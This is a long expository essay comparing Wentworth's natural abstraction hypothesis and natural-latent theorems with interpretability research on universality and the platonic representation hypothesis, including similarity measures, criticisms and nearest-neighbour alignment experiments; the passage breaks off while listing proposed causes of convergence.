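# The natural abstraction hypothesis and machine-learning research on convergent representations: parallel ideas and missing citations

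## Three research communities and one question

Since about 2020, three groups of researchers have proposed that systems that learn about the same world separately come to divide it up in much the same way. John Wentworth and others, who write on web forums about AI alignment (making AI systems act in accordance with human values), call their version the natural abstraction hypothesis. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks, call theirs universality. Academic machine-learning researchers have used several names, of which the platonic representation hypothesis, coined in 2024, is the most visible.

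The question behind all three communities is much older than their names. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, trace it in cognitive science back to John Locke, who wondered whether anyone could find out if two people experience the same colour differently. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, asked it about neural networks. They had noticed that networks with different random starting values often reach nearly the same accuracy, and they wanted to know whether the networks do so with the same internal machinery or with radically different machinery.

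In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) pose the question for two idealised reasoners that make identical predictions about everything they can both observe, but may explain those observations with different hidden quantities. They ask when one reasoner can be sure that its hidden quantities translate into the other's. They connect the difficulty to the philosopher Quine, who popularised the point that two models can agree on every testable prediction and still have quite different insides. Answering the question therefore requires comparing the models' insides as well as their predictions, and the three communities mean different things by "insides".

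### Representations, features, circuits and latents

Suppose two networks learn to sort photographs. Network A trains on pictures from city parks and network B on pictures from farms. The two collections have no photographs in common, but both include pictures of dogs, and both networks learn to detect dogs.

Each network is a stack of layers made of simple units called neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer below and passes on a number called its activation. Training adjusts the weights. When network A receives a photograph of a terrier, the activations of all 500 neurons in one layer form a list of 500 numbers. This list is A's *representation* of the photograph at that layer. The word also refers to the rule that produces the list. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) defines a representation as a function that assigns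 a vector of n numbers to each input.

A *feature* is a smaller unit, which *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines as a scalar function of the input, meaning one number per photograph. The paper treats a feature as a direction in the layer's space of activations, that is, a weighted combination of neurons, and often just a single neuron. The researchers found a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that responds to dog heads seen from any angle. But another neuron in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which have nothing obvious in common.

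A *circuit* is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. One circuit in InceptionV1 spans four layers and detects dog heads. It has separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right, which inhibit each other, and neurons at the end respond to both orientations. The network could have used a cruder method, such as looking for eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. Two networks might therefore both have a dog-head neuron but compute it differently, so the claim that networks share circuits is stronger than the claim that they share features.

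The fourth term, *latent variable* or latent, comes from statistics. It is a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly. For example, a model that observes only the pixels of a photograph might explain a patch of fur in one corner and a wet nose in another by supposing that there is a dog in the picture. The dog is then a latent. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a die with an unknown bias. An observer sees the rolls but never the bias, and if the bias were known, one roll would carry no further information about the next. A feature is something a researcher can read off a particular network, whereas a latent is a term in an explanation and need not correspond to any neuron. A feature can track a latent, and Olah and colleagues define a "pure" feature as one that responds to a single latent variable.

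### Why "the same" needs a definition

The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so we can't test whether two networks are alike by showing both the same terrier and comparing the two lists of 500 numbers position by position. Neuron 17 may detect dog heads in network A and wheels in network B. As Li and colleagues point out, anyone can shuffle the neurons of a layer, rearrange the weights to match, and get an equivalent network, even though its list of numbers would no longer match the original's position by position.

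Shuffling (the technical word is permutation) is only the mildest version of the problem. If features are directions, two networks may also hold the same arrangement of photographs turned to a different angle. Here is an invented case with two neurons per layer:

| Photograph | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Terrier | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Wolf | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| Bear | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |

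Network B's numbers are network A's after a quarter turn, and they look unrelated when compared position by position. But the similarities between the animals are the same in both networks, as measured by the inner product of two photographs within one network. The inner product is calculated by multiplying the photographs' first numbers together, multiplying their second numbers together and adding the results. In both networks, it is 0.8 for terrier and wolf, 0.6 for wolf and bear, and 0 for terrier and bear.

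Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) built their method on this in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. They measure how similar every pair of examples is within each network, then compare the two tables of similarities. If X is the matrix with one row per photograph and one column per neuron, the table of similarities is XXᵀ. Rotating the representation replaces X with XU, where UUᵀ is the identity matrix, so the new table is XUUᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. Shuffling the neurons is a special case, so it leaves the table unchanged too. The two networks have to process the same photographs, but they don't need matching neurons, or even the same number of them.

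Kornblith and colleagues chose a measure that ignores only rotation, reflection and uniform rescaling. A measure could instead ignore every invertible linear map, including maps that stretch some directions and squash others. The argument for doing so is that if one multiplies a layer's activations by an invertible matrix M and the next layer's weights by the inverse of M, the output does not change. But Kornblith and colleagues proved that once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are photographs, any such measure gives the same score to every representation, barring degenerate cases. With two photographs and two neurons, for example, a linear map can carry any two arrows that point along different lines onto any other such pair. A network that groups terriers with lorries would then match network A as well as one that groups terriers with wolves.

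Other choices of which transformations to permit are defensible. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) arranges the permitted transformations in a hierarchy from strict to lenient, and *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) constructs a different measure of distance for each choice. The choice affects the findings.

Li and colleagues trained four networks of the same design on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random starting weights. The networks' accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%. They paired each first-layer neuron in one network with its most similar counterpart in another. The best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst near 0.3, so the networks shared a core set of features, but some features appeared in only one network. Groups of neurons often covered the same small region of activation space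 even when the individual neurons did not match. *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks* (2018) allowed one network's representations to be rotated to match another's and reports much stronger agreement. A rotation explained most of the difference between networks trained independently on the same data.

*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) returned to comparing individual neurons and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Even after the best reordering, two trained networks correlated less with each other than two random networks did, at all but the narrowest widths. A further experiment in the paper suggests that individual neurons still matter within a network and are not an arbitrary choice of axes. When the experimenters applied a random rotation to the first layer's activations and retrained the network, training could not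 undo the rotation and accuracy fell significantly. A researcher who matches neurons and a researcher who allows rotations can therefore both be right when they report opposite conclusions about convergence in very similar networks.

A high correlation alone can also mislead. Olah and colleagues warn that a detector of fur texture and a sophisticated detector of dog bodies would fire on many of the same photographs, even though they are importantly different features. If one network had the first and another had the second, a correlation test might well match them. Olah and colleagues want to see the same feature in many networks, connected by the same structure of weights. Huh and colleagues compare which inputs each network treats as alike, not the weights. For Wentworth and Lorell, one reasoner's latent carries over if it is a function of the other's, whatever coordinates each uses. Evidence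 for convergence in one of these senses is not automatically evidence for convergence in the other two.

### Where each community publishes

The alignment forums are two linked websites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, which one team runs on a shared database. The AI Alignment Forum opened in 2018. Its founders preferred a forum to a journal because a forum offers immediate publication and lets readers rate quality, according to the site's 2021 question-and-answer page, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* The page calls that rating "peer review", in quotation marks. At the time, about 50 to 100 members could post without approval and promote other people's posts from LessWrong, while everyone else's submissions might wait a few days for a decision. The restriction was deliberate, and in a discussion under the post *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*,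 someone involved in setting up the site recalls that almost none of the researchers they consulted wanted to take part in an open forum. The forum vets both members and submissions heavily and aims for a higher standard than LessWrong, but it welcomes any thought one would bring up with a colleague in the lab. A result can be a theorem, a definition or a conjecture that other members find useful.

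Interpretability researchers first had their own online journal, Distill, which sent articles to outside reviewers, made the reviews of published work public, and judged articles on how well they communicated as well as on their science. *Zoom In* appeared there in 2020, in an experimental series of invited short articles with critical commentary. The volunteer editors burned out and in July 2021 announced a hiatus that has become indefinite, arguing that most papers would do better with self-publication and informal comments from colleagues (Distill, 2021). The AI company Anthropic publishes its interpretability team's papers on its own website, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, and the team writes in the introduction that it would previously have submitted to Distill. Some of the work there is openly provisional. In *Circuits Updates* (2024), the team asks readers to treat the contents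 like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues followed the model of natural science and wanted results to be falsifiable statements about small parts of one network. They thought that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what changes when its weights are edited. They gave seven separate arguments that one family of neurons detects curves, one of which was to rebuild the detectors by setting the weights by hand. They had much less evidence for universality, and described that evidence as "anecdotal".

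Academic machine learning is organized around large annual conferences. The most relevant here are the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Reviewers for ICLR 2026 bid on papers, wrote reviews, discussed them with the authors for about three weeks and sent a recommendation to an area chair. ICML area chairs must be at least as senior as junior faculty, or the equivalent in industry. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Statistics* lists 19,814 submissions, about 27% of which were accepted. The typical result is a measurement across many models, or a new method that beats older ones on a shared test. The conferences also publish some arguments. The title of Huh and colleagues' ICML 2024 paper begins with the word "Position", although the paper also contains measurements on 78 vision models.

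Conceptual work of the kind common on the forums fits badly into this system. Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, the managing editors of a planned peer-reviewed journal, describe a gap between blog posts and conference papers in their announcement, *An Alignment Journal*. They write that forums are fast but generally cannot certify quality, and that a careful theoretical paper is unlikely to get into a conference if it doesn't improve a score on an accepted benchmark. They are promoting their own journal, but the gap they describe is easy to see in the procedures above.

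Even peer-reviewed fields can overlook one another's work. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning had all studied the similarity of representations, under at least half a dozen names, with so little exchange that work in one field was duplicated in another. Missing citations between the forums and the conferences matter because they bear on whether the ideas arose independently or passed from one group to another without acknowledgement. They also bear on what each community added, since the first group to have an idea may have changed nothing if the others would have reached it anyway.

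## The natural abstraction hypothesis and natural latents

John Wentworth's version of the idea starts with the physical world and only then turns to minds. He divides the hypothesis into three claims:

1. For most physical systems, a summary far smaller than the system itself holds the information that matters far away (abstractability).
2. A wide variety of minds learn and use roughly these summaries (convergence).
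3. The summaries are, for the most part, the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language (human-compatibility).

Some of these claims could be true without the others. A world might be easy to summarise even if every species in it settled on a different summary, or machines might converge on summaries that no human could understand.

Jenner, Lang and Chan (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, divide the hypothesis further, into nine claims, and checked their reading with Wentworth in person. One claim is that natural abstractions are roughly discrete. In principle, one mind could track only a weighted sum of a gear's rotation speed and temperature, and other minds could use any of a continuum of slightly different weights. For the hypothesis to hold, speed and temperature must be natural concepts, and arbitrary mixtures of them must not be. Another claim is that a general-purpose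 mind can learn any natural abstraction it lacks. For example, someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but learns it from very few examples.

### Information that matters far away

A complete description of a sealed box of gas at a steady temperature would list the position and velocity of every molecule. The molecules collide constantly, and each collision magnifies any small error in the list, so the details of one corner of the box soon have no predictable effect on the opposite corner. However, collisions pass energy around without destroying any, so someone who wants to predict the far side of the box needs the temperature and can ignore the individual molecules.

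A much more intelligent observer would be in nearly the same position. Better physics improves the prediction until the observer understands temperature, and further improvement requires tracking almost every molecule. So a human and a superintelligent machine should both arrive at the concept of temperature, or something equivalent to it. The hypothesis extends this reasoning from gases to trees and windows. That is a big step, because no law of physics conserves windows the way energy is conserved.

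Wentworth's first general result here is the Telephone Theorem. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he explains it using a series of nested shells around some chunk of the world. The inside of a shell can affect the outside only through the shell. Each shell therefore carries at most as much information about the centre as the shell before it, and since the amount can't fall below zero, it must approach a limit. The information that remains at that limit comes from quantities that every shell passes on without loss, while noise wipes out the rest.

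Information that passes through every shell intact is present in every shell, so one can find it in many places. For example, one can work out how fast a gear is turning from any small patch of it, given the patch's distance from the axle. The velocity of a single atom, by contrast, is recorded almost nowhere else. By 2023 Wentworth had mostly moved from describing natural abstractions as information that travels far to describing them as information that is redundant in this sense. This has the advantage of not requiring a notion of distance.

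Wentworth often cites how children learn words as evidence that minds converge. There are 2^1,000,000 possible images of a million bits each, and 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort them into apples and non-apples. Finding the right way by elimination would take about 2^1,000,000 labelled examples, whereas a baby needs one or two. The baby must already have a strong expectation about which kinds of things get names. This is a good argument that people share such expectations, but they might share them because they have similar brains. Jenner and colleagues therefore treat agreement among humans as weak evidence about minds in general, and give more weight to cases like AlphaZero, a game-playing program in which researchers found human chess concepts.

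### What alignment researchers want from it

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* gives friends, trees and British pantomime as examples of things people care about. People cared about such things long before anyone had heard of quantum fields, so the inputs to human values are latents in human models of the world. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem. An AI system that is to pursue those values needs its own internal counterpart of "friend" or "tree", and its goals have to refer to that counterpart. It is not enough for the system to store information about what humans mean by the word.

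If many kinds of mind learn the same abstractions, a capable AI system will already have counterparts of human concepts, and the remaining problem is to find them and point the system's goals at them. Jenner and colleagues describe an especially fortunate case in which human values are a natural abstraction and even crude alignment methods might work. They suggest that if the hypothesis is false, researchers may need to work harder to make AI systems use human concepts.

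Interpretability has the same difficulty. A researcher who reduces a network to a simpler equivalent circuit still has to work out what the parts of the circuit represent in the outside world. This means matching latents in the network to latents in a human mind, and the two sets might not match at all. In their work on natural latents, Wentworth and David Lorell try to state conditions under which the two sets must match.

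### Two agents and two conditions

In their 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell call their two idealised reasoners Alice and Bob. The two agree on observations from two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Alice's latent is Λ^A and Bob's is Λ^B. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses.

*Mediation* is the condition that X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ). The latent accounts for whatever the two parts of the world have in common. Alice's and Bob's latents must both satisfy this condition, because a model should explain why its observables are correlated.

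*Redundancy* means that either observable alone is enough to work out the latent. Wentworth and Lorell measure how nearly this holds using entropy, H, the average uncertainty about a quantity in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a known quantity has an entropy of 0. A latent is redundant to within ε if H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε.

A *natural latent* satisfies both conditions. Either one is easy to satisfy alone, as some candidates for two well-separated chunks of the gas show:

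| Candidate latent | Makes the chunks independent? | Recoverable from either chunk alone? |
|---|---|---|
| The number 7 | No | Yes |
| Whether the gas is above 20 °C | No | Yes, unless it is very close to 20 °C |
| The temperature | Yes, very nearly | Yes, very nearly |
| The position and velocity of every molecule in chunk 1 | Yes | No |

Of the three, only the temperature passes both tests. The number 7 is trivially recoverable from anything, but it doesn't make the chunks independent. The full list of molecules in chunk 1 does, but only trivially, because anyone who has the list learns nothing more about chunk 1 by looking at chunk 2.

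### A mediator determines every redundant latent

By Theorem 1, a latent that mediates between the observables determines any latent that is redundant across them. In the table, every candidate with a "yes" in the last column is therefore a function of every candidate with a "yes" in the middle column. For example, the list of molecules in chunk 1 determines the temperature, which determines whether the gas is above 20 °C.

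The exact case has a short proof. Let Λ be the mediator and Λ′ the redundant latent. Either observable, X₁ or X₂, determines Λ′ on its own, so Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Since both equal Λ′, Λ′ is independent of itself given Λ, which is possible only if Λ′ has a single value for each value of Λ.

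Nothing in practice satisfies the conditions exactly, so it matters that the theorem degrades gently. For two observables the errors simply add up:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + ε₁ + ε₂

Here ε_med is the number of bits that X₁ and X₂ still share given Λ, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the uncertainties about Λ′ that remain after seeing X₁ alone and X₂ alone. If all three are small, the mediator Λ leaves little uncertainty about the redundant latent Λ′.

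Wentworth and Lorell give a numerical example with a coin. Carol considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0, and records the median, which shows which side came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the bias is the mediator and ε_med is exactly 0. The median of the first batch is the redundant latent, because the second batch nearly always has the same median.

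Wentworth and Lorell calculated that someone who sees only the second batch has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. A rough check gives about the same answer. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 1/√1000, or 0.03, so the second batch leaves substantial doubt about the median only if the bias lies between about 0.47 and 0.53. The bias has about a 0.06 chance of falling in that range, where the uncertainty is roughly 1 bit, so the average is about 0.06 bits. If we allow 0.058 bits for each batch, the theorem guarantees that the bias determines the median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits. But the first batch determines its own median exactly, so ε₁ is 0 and the bound falls to 0.058 bits.

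The median is not a natural latent, however. If heads won the first batch, the bias could still be almost anything from one half to 1, so the two batches remain strongly correlated. The bias itself is a better candidate, and Wentworth and Lorell expect the analogous bias of a die to be an approximate natural latent, though they don't calculate how good the approximation is. A bias is a real number, so no batch of flips can determine it exactly, and redundancy can hold only for a rounded version. Finer rounding makes the latent harder to recover from one batch, while coarser rounding leaves more correlation between the batches unexplained. The paper's one worked figure therefore illustrates Theorem 1 but doesn't measure how closely any real quantity approaches a natural latent.

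### When translation is guaranteed

According to Theorem 2, Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is a natural latent.

The "if" half follows from Theorem 1. Alice's natural latent is redundant and Bob's latent is a mediator by assumption, so Bob's determines hers.

The "only if" half holds because Alice's guarantee must cover every latent Bob is allowed to use, including X₁ itself. X₁ is a poor explanation of the world, like a list of the molecules in chunk 1 as an explanation of the gas, but Bob may use it because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. For the guarantee to hold in this case, Alice's latent must be a function of X₁. Bob could also choose X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too. It therefore meets the redundancy condition, which requires it to be a function of each observable alone. Since it also mediates by assumption, it is natural.

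The result is as strong as it is because Bob is allowed to use the raw data as his explanation. No sensible learner would do this, and a less demanding condition on Alice's latent might be enough if such learners were ruled out. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this when they call their conditions the most general "absent further constraints".

A natural latent is also the smallest mediator, since every other mediator determines it, and the largest redundant latent, since it determines every other redundant latent. If Alice and Bob both have natural latents over the same observables, each latent is a function of the other. If only Alice's latent is natural, Bob's contains all the information in hers and possibly much more.

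*Why Care About Natural Latents?* applies this to a neural network. Alice thinks that a string of numbers comes from a biased die. Bob is a large network that predicts the same numbers equally well, but its internals are hard to interpret. Suppose an interpretability researcher finds some directions in the network's activations such that, given the activations along them, the first 100 numbers are independent of the next 100. Alice can be sure that those directions encode the die's bias, although nobody designed the network to represent a die. If the researcher can also recover the same activations from either set of 100 numbers alone, the directions encode only the bias.

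Before 2025, Wentworth and Lorell worked mainly with a weaker definition, which they call stochastic. Under it, either observable alone had to provide all the available information about the latent, even if the latent remained quite uncertain. This guaranteed only that Alice's latent was a noisy function of Bob's. They conjectured that whenever a latent of the weaker kind exists, so does one of the stronger kind, with errors of a similar size. The post *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* announced a proof after four months of work and a bounty, but one step turned out to be invalid and could not be repaired. A note added a year later announced a new proof.

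### What the theorems assume

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. They may disagree about everything else and have learned from different data, so the assumption is milder than it first appears. But real agents' predictions agree only approximately, and the theorem would not apply to a human and a machine that predicts X₁ and X₂ much better than the human does.

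The agents must also agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂, and the division affects the answer. Wentworth and Lorell note that the error bound for a die's bias is poor when 1,000 rolls are treated as 1,000 observables, because the bound grows with the number of observables. It is much better when the rolls are treated as two batches of 500.

A natural latent doesn't always exist. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ each determine the same quantity and are independent given that quantity. The heights of fathers and sons, for example, have no exact natural latent. They are correlated, but the only quantity that each height determines on its own is a constant, and conditioning on a constant leaves them correlated. Wentworth and Lorell say that in practice the interesting cases will be approximate.

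None of this shows that a trained network or a brain will contain a natural latent when one is available. Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect it. A system that must pass its predictions through a limited-capacity channel should favour the smallest mediator, and a system that must cope with the loss of any single input should favour redundant quantities. Both reasons are plausible, but the paper presents them as intuitions and doesn't prove a theorem about learning. It is also unclear how widely natural latents apply. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* calls them "a fairly low-level tool" and says everyday concepts such as cars and trees are likely to require more complicated structures built from several of them.

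### Criticisms, replies and what changed in 2025

Most of the detailed technical criticism dates from March 2023, when Jenner and colleagues published one review and another alignment researcher published a second. Both predate the 2025 paper, so readers can check which of their criticisms it addresses.

Both reviews object to the role of infinity. The Telephone Theorem describes only what happens in the limit of infinite distance. Jenner and colleagues point out that the gear's speed matters to someone standing a few feet away but is lost in the noise in another galaxy. They argue that the concepts people use belong to intermediate distances, where the theorem doesn't apply. The other reviewer questioned Wentworth at length about the mathematics and came away with a theorem that needed infinitely many variables. The reviewer complained that it could not explain the concept of a window, because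 there are only finitely many windows. Wentworth conceded in reply that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend his results to finite cases.

The 2025 paper closes this gap with theorems that need only two observables and have error bounds in bits. Someone still has to choose the scale by deciding, for example, whether X₁ and X₂ are patches of one gear or regions of two galaxies, but the mathematics now applies to either.

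It also supplies missing proofs. Jenner and colleagues wrote the first full proof of the Telephone Theorem, but found only proof sketches for the claims about redundancy and about minimal latents, the smallest latents that make the observables independent. Wentworth told them that one of his proofs was wrong. It was meant to show that, given the redundant information, the rest of a system follows a mathematically simple kind of distribution. He put the chance that this claim was false at 80%. The 2025 paper doesn't rely on that claim, and it fully proves its own claims about minimal latents.

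There has been less progress on explaining why the world should have small summaries. Wentworth had generalised a classical result in statistics, the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem. In his version, if a small summary captures everything that a large system reveals about some underlying parameters, then most of the system follows a distribution from a convenient family. The second reviewer objected that the theorem assumed the summary existed, which was what needed explaining. Wentworth agreed that this was a big gap. Jenner and colleagues made a similar complaint about his claim that low-dimensional summaries were "basically proven", since no theorem addressed their dimension. The 2025 paper gives conditions under which a natural latent exists, but it doesn't argue that much of the physical world meets them, beyond informal examples such as the gas. One of the three reviewers later wrote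 that they and Wentworth disagreed less than expected, but that his writing about the work was still "wildly more optimistic" than the reviewer's own view.

Natural latents still depend on the choice of variables. Jenner and colleagues imagine two particles on a line, either both on the left or both on the right. If the variables are the two positions, either one determines the side, so the side is redundant. Physicists also describe such a system by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. In that description only the centre of mass determines the side, so the side is no longer redundant. Neither description is obviously the right one. The 2025 paper assumes that Alice and Bob have already agreed on a division into variables, or will converge on one, and so it assumes some shared abstraction from the start.

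Jenner and colleagues point out another gap, which concerns what counts as the same concept. Information theory ignores how much computation it takes to extract information. If Bob stores an encrypted copy of Alice's latent, his copy contains the same information and hers is a function of it, but recovering hers might take longer than the age of the universe. A guarantee that one latent is a function of another is therefore of little use to someone who wants to read concepts out of a network. Theorem 2 has this limitation, because "is a function of" includes functions that nobody could compute.

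The other gap is discreteness. In 2023 the mathematics defined all of a system's redundant information as a whole, with no way to divide it into separate concepts, and it still has none. Suppose the natural latent shared by two patches of a gear consists of its speed and its temperature together. Then the sum and difference of those two numbers contain the same information and form an equally good natural latent. The theorems identify the combined information but don't explain why people divide it into "speed" and "temperature".

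### Do different minds really converge?

The 2024 essay *Abstractions are not Natural* makes a more basic objection. It argues that when two systems converge on the same abstractions, they do so almost entirely because the systems are similar. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue", a person who has never encountered a laptop won't have the concept of one, and no amount of teaching will give a tarantula the concept "Bulgaria". If the hypothesis holds only for minds with similar senses, surroundings, limitations and goals, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems form identical concepts.

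The essay's best example isolates the effect of goals on concepts. An agent moves a cursor around a 6 × 6 pixel board and can flip the pixel under the cursor between black and white. System A scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. System B scores a point for each white pixel on the outer rim and each black pixel in the inner 4 × 4 square. Both see the same board and have to keep their programs short. A will probably develop the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and B the concepts "rim" and "middle". A third system with A's goal but unlimited memory might develop no concepts, since it could store a separate instruction for every pixel.

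In the first reply under the essay, a commenter defends the hypothesis point by point. The commenter agrees that systems need mostly the same environment to converge, but argues that they don't need the same senses, because people can't see infrared or radio waves and still came to use both concepts as their abilities grew. According to the commenter, one standard way to falsify the hypothesis would be to find that systems with different goals or limitations failed to converge, even though their goals required fairly general abilities and they had acquired those abilities. Narrower systems would use only some of the natural abstractions, but would draw them from the same discrete set. A mind could in principle avoid natural abstractions by simulating the world in full detail, but this would require exponential amounts of computation or data.

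The pixel game isn't a counterexample on these terms, because it requires no general abilities. The board also starts in a random configuration. If its pixels are independent of one another, a constant already satisfies both conditions for a natural latent, so "top half" and "rim" are not natural abstractions of the board by the 2025 definition. They come from the scoring rules. Another commenter made the related point that if A and B played on the same board, each would need the other's concepts to predict the other's moves.

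This defence protects the hypothesis but narrows its scope. Minds plainly form concepts that reflect their own goals, and the theorems don't cover those concepts. The theorems also don't establish the claim about capable, general minds. When asked in the AXRP interview which agents were supposed to converge, Wentworth said the mathematics didn't address the question yet, and the 2025 paper doesn't address it either. Jenner and colleagues noted that no theorem showed that training or evolution favours natural abstractions, and the paper doesn't contain one. Wentworth regards the hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim. Testing the disputed part would require generally capable systems with different goals in the same environment, and a way to compare their concepts without deciding beforehand which ones are natural.

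## The platonic representation hypothesis and how it is measured

Academic machine-learning researchers have studied convergence mainly by measuring it. Wentworth and Lorell ask when two minds must share a concept, whereas Huh and colleagues measured how similarly other people's trained networks arrange the same inputs. According to their platonic representation hypothesis, networks with different training data, objectives and modalities (kinds of input, such as images or text) are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows that objects cast on a wall. Photographs and sentences correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that networks learn an increasingly accurate model of the reality that produces them.

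Earlier researchers used the phrase "Anna Karenina scenario" for the possibility that all networks that perform well represent the world in the same way. Huh and colleagues add that this shared representation reflects the statistics of the world that produced the data. Their experiments test whether networks become more alike as they improve. They base the claim about the world's statistics on a separate mathematical argument about an idealised world.

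### The mutual nearest-neighbour score

Huh and colleagues start from the same table of similarities that Kornblith and colleagues use, and call it a kernel. Each entry is an inner product, written ⟨ , ⟩. A model that processes only images and a model that processes only text have no inputs in common, so comparing them requires images with captions. If yᵢ is the caption of image xᵢ, the two kernels are:

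K_img(i, j) = ⟨f_img(xᵢ), f_img(xⱼ)⟩

K_text(i, j) = ⟨f_text(yᵢ), f_text(yⱼ)⟩

Both tables have one row per captioned image, so one can check whether two images are close together in the vision model when their captions are close together in the language model.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score uses only part of this information. For each item i, let N_A(i) be the k items most similar to it in model A, and N_B(i) the k items most similar to it in model B. For n items the score is:

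score = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Suppose k is 3 and the item is a photograph of a terrier. If its nearest neighbours are a poodle, a fox and a wolf in model A, and a poodle, a wolf and a cat in model B, the models share two neighbours out of three and the terrier scores 2/3. The score for the pair of models is the average over all items. It does not depend on the order of the neighbours, how close they are, or anything outside the two lists.

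Huh and colleagues first tried centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure from Kornblith and colleagues that compares the whole of both tables. It showed only a very weak trend, even among models of the same modality. They argue that CKA is too strict for their purpose, since it may not matter exactly how similar an orange is to Bill Gates. That is a sensible reason to prefer a local measure, but they chose one after CKA had given a weak result, so it matters whether the finding depends on the choice. When they compared vision models with one another, most measures agreed closely. Between vision and language models, the results varied with the measure, and the trend became clearer as they shrank the neighbourhood.

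### The two main experiments

In the first experiment, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models using 1,000 photographs of places from the Places-365 dataset, with k = 10. They rated the models on the 19 classification tasks of the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB). They trained a linear classifier on each model's representations and counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best result among the 78. They then grouped the models by the share of tasks solved and averaged the similarity scores within each group. Models that solved many tasks were more similar to one another than models that solved few.

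This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of competence, because the models also differed in their training data. Of the 78 models, 49 had the same design and type of objective but learned from different collections of images, many of them synthetic. If the weakest models are the ones that learned from the strangest images, the experiment partly shows that unusual training data make a network both weak and different from the others.

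The second experiment is more surprising because it compared models trained on different modalities. The language models came from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA). Most of the vision models had learned from images without captions, except for versions of CLIP, which was trained to match images with their captions. Huh and colleagues compared the models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, again with k = 10. Nobody knew in advance which layers would match, so they compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reported the highest score.

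They plotted this score against how well each language model predicted a separate sample of web text. The relationship was roughly linear, with better language models having neighbourhoods more like those of the vision models. CLIP scored higher than the vision models trained without captions, and its score fell after further training on image classification alone. Language models with higher scores also did better on tests of common sense and, among the stronger models, on mathematical word problems.

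### What does a score of 0.16 mean?

The highest score in the second experiment was about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, which means that an image and its caption shared on average about 1.6 of their 10 nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement with major differences left to explain.

If both lists of neighbours were random, each of the 10 items in one list would have a 10 in 1,023 chance of appearing in the other. The expected score would then be about 0.01, so 0.16 is around sixteen times the chance level.

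Taking the best pair of layers raises that level somewhat, because the highest of many chance scores is usually above their average. A vision model with 24 layers and a language model with 32 have 768 pairs to choose from. Deeper models have more, and better models tend to be deeper, so alignment could appear to rise with model quality even if it doesn't. The effect is small for the neighbour score, however. A rough calculation that treats the 1,024 items as independent puts the best score among 768 unrelated layer pairs at about 0.013.

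A more useful comparison is with models that ought to agree, and *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann et al., 2026) reports several. On the same Wikipedia captions, the best layers of a recent vision model and a recent language model scored 0.143, while two vision models scored 0.538 and two language models about 0.5. The practical ceiling on this test is therefore closer to 0.5 than to 1.

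Caption quality also affects the score. With careful human-written captions, separately trained vision and language models scored above 0.3, higher than the agreement between CLIP's image and text halves. A newer model trained on both modalities scored higher still. Part of the gap between 0.16 and 1 therefore comes from short, noisy Wikipedia captions and from the strictness of the score. But even with good captions, a vision model and a language model agree much less than two models of the same modality.

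### Three proposed causes

Huh and colleagues suggest three pressures that could make networks more alike as they grow.

The multitask scaling hypothesis is that the more tasks a network must perform, the fewer representations will work. A network that only has to tell daytime photographs from nighttime ones can succeed with almost any representation that records brightness. If it must also recognise animals, judge distances and read signs, most of those representations fail. Training on more data has a similar effect, since each example adds a constraint.

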